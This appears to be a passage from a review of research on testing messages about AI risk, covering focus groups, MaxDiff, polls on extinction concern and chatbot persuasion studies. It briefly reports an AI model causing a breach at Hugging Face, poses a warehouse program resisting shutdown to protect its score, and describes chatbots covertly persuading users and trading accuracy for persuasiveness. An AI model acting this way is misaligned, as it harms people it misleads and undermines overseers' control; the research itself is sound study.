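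Focus groups can be useful even without a script to test. One AI safety organisation held roughly 65 sessions to learn what people already assumed about AI and which kinds of evidence surprised them. It wanted to make videos that corrected specific misunderstandings.

### The optimistic script

Engagious also tested a script opposing the safety campaign's position, with claims that AI would greatly improve health, lifespan, food production and the economy, and would be an infinitely patient tutor for children. Participants did not believe many of these claims and doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use.

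Other research makes the optimistic case look stronger. *The Two Distinct Realities of AI Adoption* (Holtz and Hobson, 2026) describes a study in which the communications consultancy FGS Global surveyed more than 7,000 people in seven countries. Participants rated AI as the least trusted technology in widespread use, but 37% became more positive after hearing about its benefits.

The two results may both be accurate. FGS Global's figure is a share of people, so it is compatible with a small average change or with a similar number of people becoming more negative. The audiences also differed, since Engagious worked only with committed liberals and conservatives in the United States. The scripts may matter most, because a promise of cheaper medicines is easier to believe than one of miraculous longevity. A firm testing a safety message has no particular reason to write the best case against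 it, so a fairer test would use a script that the AI industry had written and approved.

### Whether people can tell what will persuade

MaxDiff surveys and dial tests both record how people react to a message while judging it. Researchers call this perceived persuasiveness and distinguish it from actual persuasiveness, the change a message causes in attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Campaigns use perceived persuasiveness to predict actual persuasiveness, but the prediction is often poor.

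Research appears to support testing messages by asking people how effective they find them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis, combined 40 earlier results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. It concluded that such judgements were valuable for developing campaigns.

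But the correlation compares people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. People who are already worried about AI tend to find any warning persuasive and are also readier to sign a petition, which produces a strong correlation even if the warnings have no effect. The invented figures below show how this can mislead a campaign. Equal numbers of worried and unworried people read one of two messages, rate it out of ten and then decide whether to sign a petition.

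| Readers | Message | Average rating | Share who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried | Jobs | 9 | 40% |
| Already worried | Extinction | 8 | 50% |
| Not worried | Jobs | 5 | 10% |
| Not worried | Extinction | 4 | 20% |

People who give high ratings are much more likely to sign. But the message about jobs has a higher average rating than the other message (7 versus 6) and gets fewer signatures (25% versus 35%), so a campaign that chose by average rating would choose the message that is less effective at getting signatures.

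A 2018 review covered 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message that people judged more persuasive was more effective 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rankings by perceived and actual persuasiveness was −0.05.

MaxDiff removes one source of error from such judgements by counting generous and harsh raters equally, but it does not make people better at knowing what will change their minds. The Seismic ranking may still be right, though the precision of its scores is not evidence for that.

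*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In two pretests, people rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then randomly assigned four messages to different people. All four increased people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently did better than the standard one. A message that appealed to reciprocity seemed to do better in one study, but not when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

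Professional judgement does not seem to be a reliable way to choose persuasive messages. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who work in politics and members of the public to predict which messages would be more effective. The researchers gathered 172 written messages, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public.

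Experts have done better in some other settings. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about masks would compare with a baseline message. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were somewhat related to the results. But every group expected the messages to work better than they did. A campaign's consultant may therefore be somewhat better than a layperson at guessing which message will work best, but still overestimate its effect.

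These forecasts are hard partly because alternative messages often differ very little in effect. A review of research on message design found that choosing the form that works better on average usually gains little, and that the same choice can backfire in the next campaign. People asked to pick the best message will still pick one when the messages are nearly equal in effect.

Randomised experiments that measure attitudes or intentions are a practical alternative. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A campaign can often learn which of two messages works better without tracking people's behaviour for months. Not everyone who intends to sign a petition will sign it, but the message that raises intentions more will usually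 raise signatures more too.

Political campaigns that can afford it already work this way. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advert. At that rate, testing 18 messages about AI would take more than 14,000 respondents, about 14 times as many as the Seismic study had. A group with less money could use MaxDiff to drop the messages that hardly anyone likes, then run a randomised experiment on the best three or four. Keeping one low-ranked message in the experiment would be a sensible check on the ranking.

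### The case for salience and action

Campaigners can reply that, like Trippenbach and colleagues, they mainly want to raise the salience of AI, not change beliefs. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that Americans ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other. If low salience is the obstacle, a message that makes existing supporters angry enough to call a legislator may help a campaign more than one that persuades more people that extinction is possible.

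The defence is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, which concern belief. The Social Change Lab's British trial measured willingness to act, so it supports the defence more directly. The first round of dial tests also suggests that people may support safety rules without believing in a catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday concerns to win rules that would also reduce extreme risks. Outrage about chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit the process could stall. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that escaped human control, and the industry might organise against a campaign it could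 portray as a moral panic.

The defence also needs a measure of action, which the MaxDiff survey did not provide. Respondents chose between sentences, and the test did not involve signing a petition or calling a representative. If people are poor judges of what persuades them, they may also be poor judges of what would get them to act. The focus groups gave a specific reason for doubt, since the people most worried about their jobs often saw no political remedy.

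A national ranking may not suit a group that wants to mobilise a minority. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues sorted respondents into 20 types and identified two as promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, often protest and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older, richer and more likely to sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, climate change and the use of AI in war. A message about office jobs might appeal to the first type but not the second. To choose a message for World Guardians, a campaign would need that group's ranking of the 18 messages rather than the average American's.

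In Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025), Shenker-Osorio, who advises progressive campaigns in the United States, criticises them for focusing on persuasion at the expense of mobilisation. She also argues that most message testing, including MaxDiff and randomised experiments, fails to reflect how people come across campaigns. People hear a slogan many times, often from friends, and rarely compare it with three others. This is a fair criticism of both methods, but a randomised experiment can come closer to real life, for example by showing adverts in some towns and not others, whereas MaxDiff depends on that artificial comparison.

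Not all campaigners have followed the Seismic study's advice. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched a campaign on the risk of extinction, with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor adverts in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thought the video would not convince newcomers. It warns that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but it does not define the word or explain why such a system would be dangerous, and some viewers might connect the word with President Trump's new name for AI. In rcc's view, the video makes people feel that extinction would be bad, which they already knew.

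Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill people, so a short advert could build on that. The dial tests give rcc some support, because the July script also called for worry about catastrophe without showing why it was plausible. But that script was an argument from authority played to a focus group, not a film shown in a cinema, and an advert may achieve what its makers wanted if it sends even a small share of viewers to a website.

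## Repeated opinion polls and the effect of news

In a repeated opinion poll, pollsters ask a new sample of people the same question every few months or years. Unlike in a message test, they do not show people a message first. Any real change in the answers reflects whatever people encountered between polls, including campaigns, news and their own use of AI, so repeated polls can show that the public's views have changed but not why. Such polls are also scarce. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys about AI capture only a single moment.

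### Americans who name AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has surveyed Americans five times with the open question from its media tests. Respondents list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and the Observatory counts those who include AI as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in summer 2026.

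With 300 people in each survey, luck in who takes part can shift the result by several points. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares in two surveys, the margin of error for the change between them is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300)

| Surveys | Share naming AI | Change (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | +5 | 4.7 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | +3 | 5.5 |
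| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | +9 | 6.3 |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | 24% to 34% | +10 | 7.2 |

The last two rises clearly exceed the margin of error. The first, from 7% to 12%, only just exceeds it, and would not if the unrounded figures were 7.4% and 11.6%. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is rising faster than before. If the last survey took place eight months after the one before it, the rate rose from about 0.45 points a month to 1.25. But both figures depend on the December 2025 survey, so if that result was a little low by chance, the earlier rise would look slower than it was and the later one faster. The difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the acceleration is unproven.

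These margins of error assume a random sample of Americans, which Prolific does not provide. People who answer surveys for money may hear more about AI than other Americans do. The rise between polls is better evidence than the level in any one poll, because the Observatory used the same method each time.

### How the question changes the picture

Concern fell on a different question, although the Observatory's share did not fall over roughly the same period. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs.

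Both trends may be real. An open question measures what comes to mind, while YouGov's question measures how people react to an idea they are given. More people could have started to associate AI with extinction while fewer of them worried about it. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since people may choose it if extinction seems likely to them or if they think it would be terrible.

Results vary even more with other question formats. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov had people choose likely causes of extinction from a list. In a poll for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters on both extinction and political priorities.

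| What people had to do | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name three possible causes of extinction, without a list | December 2025 | 24% named AI |
| Pick up to three likely causes from a list | August 2025 | 16% picked robots or AI, 55% nuclear war |
| Say how likely AI is to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| Say whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% said likely |
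| Name their two most important political issues | May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |

Differences in wording and samples probably explain most of the gap between the third and fourth rows, so the two rows are not good evidence that fear of AI halved in seven months. The list reminded people of asteroids, pandemics and volcanoes, which may be why fewer people chose AI from it than named AI unprompted in the Observatory's survey.

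The Yahoo poll also shows how readily people agree with a statement put to them. 63% of respondents thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. Android Central reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have agreed with both statements. Both could be true, since a system could escape human control without surpassing human intelligence, but few respondents are likely to have reasoned this way.

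Naming a specific danger can also increase concern. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later in the same questionnaire, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race is also concerned about it ending from any cause.

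Smaller changes in wording made less difference. An earlier YouGov poll had mentioned "profound risks" before asking about extinction, and critics thought this had biased the answers. When YouGov moved that question to later in the survey, the total stayed at 46%. YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with arguments from both sides. With roughly 330 people per version, these differences are within sampling error.

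### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September 2026, after two months of alarming news. In July, OpenAI had admitted that one of its models caused the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company on 8 September, and his resignation post brought the term "p(doom)" to a wide public. His colleague Evan Hubinger then estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%.

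CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people", but wanted development slowed rather than stopped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

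The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. They recruit their panel by random selection, so their sample is probably more representative than one of volunteers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

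These majorities are large, but it is much less clear that the news produced them. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% already said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Excluding them, the share was 75%, so opinion may even have softened by September.

Comparisons within one polling organisation are safer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With 1,277 respondents in September and a similar number in August, the margin of error for that change would be nearly four points, so the rise could be due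 to chance.

National totals can also hide movement in one group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The party gap on the pace of AI may have widened very recently. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the figures at 76% and 54% in the September AP-NORC poll. The pollsters and answer options differed, so some of the widening may not be real.

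### Campaigns, incidents or better machines

The rise in unprompted awareness has at least three possible causes: more capable AI systems, serious incidents, and campaign messages. These overlap because more capable systems cause more serious incidents, which campaigners use in their messages.

Campaign videos alone probably cannot explain the latest rise. Ten per cent of American adults is about 27 million people. One paid collaboration brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, and the science episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If every view had come from a different American adult who then started naming AI, the two videos would account for little more than one percentage point. Larger advertising campaigns could have done more, and campaigners may have influenced journalists and politicians.

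Prominent warnings do not reliably raise awareness on their own either. In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The British summit followed in November. Yet the Observatory's share rose by only three points between April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune (2026) argues that AI still mostly astonished people when Hinton gave his warning, and that the public was readier to listen by the time Coxon resigned. Axios points out that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

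The incidents of summer 2026 fit the timing of the last rise, but they cannot explain the earlier nine-point rise. Although most people in the August dial tests had not heard of the Hugging Face breach, a ten-point rise requires only one person in ten to change their answer, so news that most people missed could still have caused it.

AI's growing capability is the best candidate explanation for the earlier rise, though the evidence is indirect. Opinion also shifted in Australia, where American party politics has much less influence. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share of Australians who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, with similar rises across age, education and income groups. But Americans do not feel they have learned more about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% thought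 they knew a great deal or a good amount about it in March, compared with 47% a year earlier.

A weekly survey could help separate the causes. News should produce a jump within days, perhaps followed by a fall, while growing capability should produce a slower rise. Campaigners could advertise in randomly chosen cities and compare awareness there with awareness elsewhere. Pollsters could also re-interview people and ask which incidents they had heard of. They could start with the AI questions in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which the centre put to about 1,300 adults in early spring and again in June and July. Repeating those questions now would show what changed after September's warnings.

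News alone does not easily explain the political split. Conservatives also heard about the resignation and the breach, but their concern was no higher than in 2023. People may have interpreted the same events through their politics, since Senator Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence while President Trump opposed a slowdown.

### Whether extinction warnings had failed

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. This was part of their case for talking about jobs and children. They thought concern about losing control of AI was steady at around 60%, and saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing.

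Later polls have made the second claim out of date. The Observatory recorded 24% a month after the claim was made and 34% the following summer, and concern among liberals is well above its 2023 level. The 60% figure was also weak evidence of stability, because it came from separate surveys, including one by the British government in 2023 and the Seismic Foundation's own five-country survey in 2025. A steady total could also have hidden opposite changes among liberals and conservatives.

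The argument about mobilisation has held up better. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, including 25% who left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so put AI in their top two. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 other voters. Expecting extinction therefore made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a leading issue. However, the poll was taken before the summer's incidents, and Jain expects opinion to change quickly if a theoretical danger becomes real.

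### What audiences worry about and object to

A speaker who opens with extinction is likely to face an audience with other worries. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, followed by job losses. Superintelligence came thirteenth, but many of the scores in the middle were too close to rank reliably. Every concern, including superintelligence, averaged above "somewhat concerned", except the possibility that AI might suffer.

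The survey found no clear link between political orientation and overall concern, and Travis M. wrote that AI had not become politicised "yet". Within a year, other polls showed wide gaps between the parties.

Clearer Thinking also gave a random half of the participants longer descriptions with examples. That half's average concern was 0.14 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra information is unlikely to change many minds. But 0.14 points is 3.5% of the scale, about the same as some effects in much larger experiments, and 403 people were too few to rule out an effect of that size.

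People who reject the risk give varied reasons. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could fall into more than one category.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not dangerous yet | 21.6% |
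| People will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement's wording probably inflated the first category, because many people objected to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Some of them might still have supported rules for AI. Younger people were more likely than older ones to name other priorities, often climate change. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, so answering an objection may not change their view.

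Some of the objections depended on what AI could do in 2023. One person, who could not get Siri to take down text messages reliably, felt that catastrophe was a long way off. Others trusted that a machine would do only what people had programmed it to do, a belief that is harder to hold after the Hugging Face breach. Asking the same question again could help explain the rise in awareness. Fewer people should now object that AI is not dangerous yet if better machines changed their minds, while the belief that people will stay in control should have declined most if the incidents were the cause.

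## Whether changed attitudes last, reflect understanding and lead to action

Most message tests end within minutes of the message, whereas polls track public opinion for years. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of experiments in which AI systems tried to change people's minds, notes that nearly all measured opinions immediately afterwards and few followed up later. A higher score right after a message may fade within weeks, rest on a misunderstanding or lead to no action.

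### What remained after a month

Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment on blog readers seems to be the only published test of a message about AI risk with a follow-up survey several weeks later. Concern rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale straight after the essays, then fell by about 0.2 points over the next month. Slate Star Codex reports that roughly two-thirds of the effect lasted. Readers of the AI essays were still significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo essay, so the blog's other posts that month cannot easily explain the difference.

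The first survey had 3,627 respondents, but the follow-up had only 2,347. If readers whom the AI essays failed to convince were more likely to skip the follow-up, the effect would look more durable than it was. The readers were also unusual in that only about 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk.

Research on other subjects helps show how fast persuasion fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued with British adults about political issues, and some participants gave their views again a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers, with a follow-up after five to ten months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion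 has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a smaller trial in which paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. It measures the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Message | Time since message | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on AI risk | 1 month | 0.5 on 1–10 | About 0.3 | About two-thirds |
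| Chatbot in favour of social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 | 60% |
| Chatbots on political issues, 2025 study | 1 month | About 10 on 0–100 | About 4 | 36–42% |
| Chatbots on political issues, 2026 study | 5–10 months | 12.9 on 0–100 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same issues | 5–10 months | 7.3 on 0–100 | 0.4 | 5% |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Some effects fade much sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think, but most of the increase had gone within a week.

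At Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the risk rose by 6.4 points. If that increase faded at the same rate as in the 2025 study, about 2.5 points would remain after a month. The real figure could be higher, because an hour hearing a speaker in person may leave a stronger impression than a ten-minute chat, and some of the audience probably went home with the book. Kestin and Soares could find out by sending the same question to people who had agreed to a follow-up.

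The form of a message may affect how long its effect lasts. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a chatbot argued for legal kidney sales using four kinds of argument. All four shifted opinion at first, but after seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect. About 90 participants per group remained by then (449 of the original 632 in total), so the other arguments may have had lasting effects too small to detect. Wilson's story about gradual loss of control would be a good candidate for a similar follow-up.

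### A course that measured literacy by asking people

The Open University of Cyprus ran a free online course called "AI in Everyday Life" from April to June 2025, for adults without a technical background. Each of its eight units had short videos, a quiz and usually an assignment, and there was a live session every week. The course dealt with familiar uses of AI, such as search, recommendations and facial recognition, rather than with catastrophe. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues evaluated it in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants answered two questionnaires before and after the course, one on attitudes and one on AI literacy, using scales from 1 to 5.

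| Measure | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy overall | 3.78 | 4.06 | Yes |
| Recognising AI | 3.79 | 4.17 | Yes |
| Using AI | 3.86 | 4.15 | Yes |
| Judging AI tools | 3.49 | 3.89 | Yes |
| Ethics | 3.99 | 4.03 | No |
| Positive attitudes | 3.79 | 3.87 | Yes |
| Negative attitudes | 2.73 | 2.76 | No |

The literacy scores are self-ratings. For example, people said how well they could choose a suitable AI application for a task, but nobody watched them choose one. A higher rating could mean that they had become better at it or only that they felt more comfortable. The flat score for ethics could mean that participants learned little, or that they learned enough about bias and privacy to judge themselves more strictly.

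The quizzes did test knowledge, with average scores between 7.0 and 9.2 out of 10. Kasinidou and colleagues take these scores as support for the self-ratings. But there was no quiz at the start, so participants might have scored just as well then. This is plausible because 78% of those who finished had a master's degree or a doctorate. The lowest average came from the unit on trustworthy AI, which covered ethics and European law. Yet 94.4% of the finishers who returned an evaluation form said they could explain the ethical and social issues that AI raises. The quizzes may have differed in difficulty, but this contrast is a good reason not to rely on the form.

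Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished. Attendance at the live sessions fell from 167 in the first week to 56 in the last. Only 13 of the people who dropped out explained why, and most cited a lack of time. Those who found the course dull or too difficult may not have replied. The results therefore come from people who were interested enough to sign up and stayed for eight units.

### How to test understanding

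The simplest improvement is to give a knowledge test before the talk as well as after it. But repeating the same questions can itself raise scores. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a study in which Americans, a week after using a chatbot, seemed to have kept what they had gained from it. The researchers traced this entirely to repeated questions. In India and Singapore, the chatbot group's advantage shrank within the week.

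Organisers can avoid this by writing two sets of questions of similar difficulty. Half the audience answers set A before the talk and set B afterwards, and the other half does the reverse. If set B is easier, it raises the "after" scores of one half and the "before" scores of the other, so the two effects roughly cancel out in the average gain.

A comprehension test can also show whether people took in the material. To screen out careless readers, Hou and colleagues set short tests after each article in their experiment on human-like wording and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right, which removed 85 of 900 responses. An organiser could instead report the scores as a result and check whether the people whose views changed most were those who had understood the article.

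Questions about an argument should test more than recall. Ruth, the library visitor, explained after the talk that a machine might resist shutdown because it "couldn't finish its task if it were off". She may have understood the point, or only remembered the speaker's sentence. A better question would give her a case the speaker never mentioned. For example, a program that runs a warehouse earns a score for every parcel it ships, and the staff plan to switch it off for a week. Why might it try to stop them, even if it feels nothing? A second question could ask for the best objection to this argument. Someone who thinks Soares is completely wrong should be able to get full marks on both. The marker should not know which answers people wrote before the talk.

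Knowledge can fade too, so a later test is useful. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a tailored conversation about a misconception with a neutral conversation and a textbook passage, then repeated the misconceptions survey after ten days and two months. It also reported dropout at two months, which was 11% for the tailored conversation, 20% for the neutral one and 8% for the textbook passage. Readers need these figures to tell whether a group retained more or just lost its weaker students.

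*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a rise in confidence, but this is a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because a fluent speaker can make people more confident without helping them understand. Someone who learned how widely experts disagree might sensibly become less sure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot from a persuader was as strongly associated with the inaccurate claims in the conversation as with the accurate ones. People also seemed not to notice the errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

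People do not seem to need to remember an argument correctly to be persuaded by it. In Sheen's second experiment, on free trade, people who remembered the conversation vividly changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference.

### Signing a petition and changing one's mind

Most experiments on messages about AI measure only opinions or intentions. For example, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) asked 2,142 Americans what they intended to do after reading about AI's environmental effects. Even a message that provokes a strong reaction may not change opinions. In both experiments in *The As-If Machine*, personalised stories made two distant policy risks feel closer, but their effect on attitudes was less dependable.

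*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reported two experiments that measured real actions by 14,779 British adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. In most cases the chatbot tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The comparison group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign a petition by going to a separate website, entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates.

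The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. It also led people to give the organisation behind the petition about 8 pence more of their bonus in the first experiment, and made them 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to it rather than elsewhere in the second.

The researchers also checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, but this does not prove that the two are unrelated. With so few strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

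Of the chatbot's strategies, giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but increased petition signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the chatbot combine all the techniques increased signing by 23.7 points. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A conversation can therefore change people's opinions without getting them to sign, and vice versa.

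These findings conflict with *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, the comparison of 317 studies in which the message that did better on attitudes usually also did better on behaviour. That evidence covers many more messages, so attitudes are still a reasonable guide when a campaign cannot measure anything else. But signatures on an online petition are easy to count, so a campaign that wants signatures should count them.

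### What carries over to talks and adverts

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their petition experiments had a captive audience, because people were paid for the conversation. In November 2026, a study by Velez and colleagues gave a clearer idea of the size of this advantage. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot for their everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

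The eight weeks of quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, those changes would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. Forty per cent of the people in the eight-week group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The arguments were also brief and discreet, so lack of exposure may not explain the whole difference. But a similar chatbot had moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations in the trial on social media, when the researchers paid people to discuss the subject.

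A survey that pays people to watch an advert can overstate how many minds it would change in a campaign, where many people won't watch to the end. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Suppose a video about AI changes the minds of 10% of the people who finish it. If a campaign shows it to 1,000 people online and 100 finish it, ten people change their minds, or 1% of the audience. A survey that paid everyone to watch would have reported 10%.

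A written advert also cannot respond to its reader. In the 2025 study, the opinions of people who talked to a chatbot shifted 41% to 52% more than those of people who read a 200-word message by the same AI model. Reading therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation on opinions. The researchers did not test whether reading would do as well at producing signatures.

Talks are closer to the experiments in some ways. The audience is in the room, the speaker can answer questions, and the organiser can ask for an action before anyone leaves. People who come to a talk on AI risk also tend to be sympathetic, which should help if action rises mainly among existing supporters. Most people surveyed at Harvard already agreed strongly that the risk should be a global priority, but many of them had perhaps never written to a politician. An organiser who measured only their opinions could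 miss the talk's most useful effect, which may be getting them to act.

However, a speaker addresses everyone at once, while a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts. Human persuaders also had smaller effects than chatbots in one-on-one conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' test of donations to Save the Children, chatbots raised giving by 21 pence per £1 bonus and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered people another chance to donate four and a half months later. Signing a petition once is also much easier than going to a meeting or calling a legislator, so a 20-point gain in petition signing may not carry over to those actions.

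### Persuasive messages with more errors

A campaign that chooses messages only by how well they persuade may end up with less accurate ones. In 2025 experiments later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but it also made the models' claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others.

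The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would persuade someone most, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. Among open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A campaign that drafts a dozen slogans and keeps the top scorer makes the same kind of choice. It can mislead people without anyone intending to, because the score doesn't penalize false claims.

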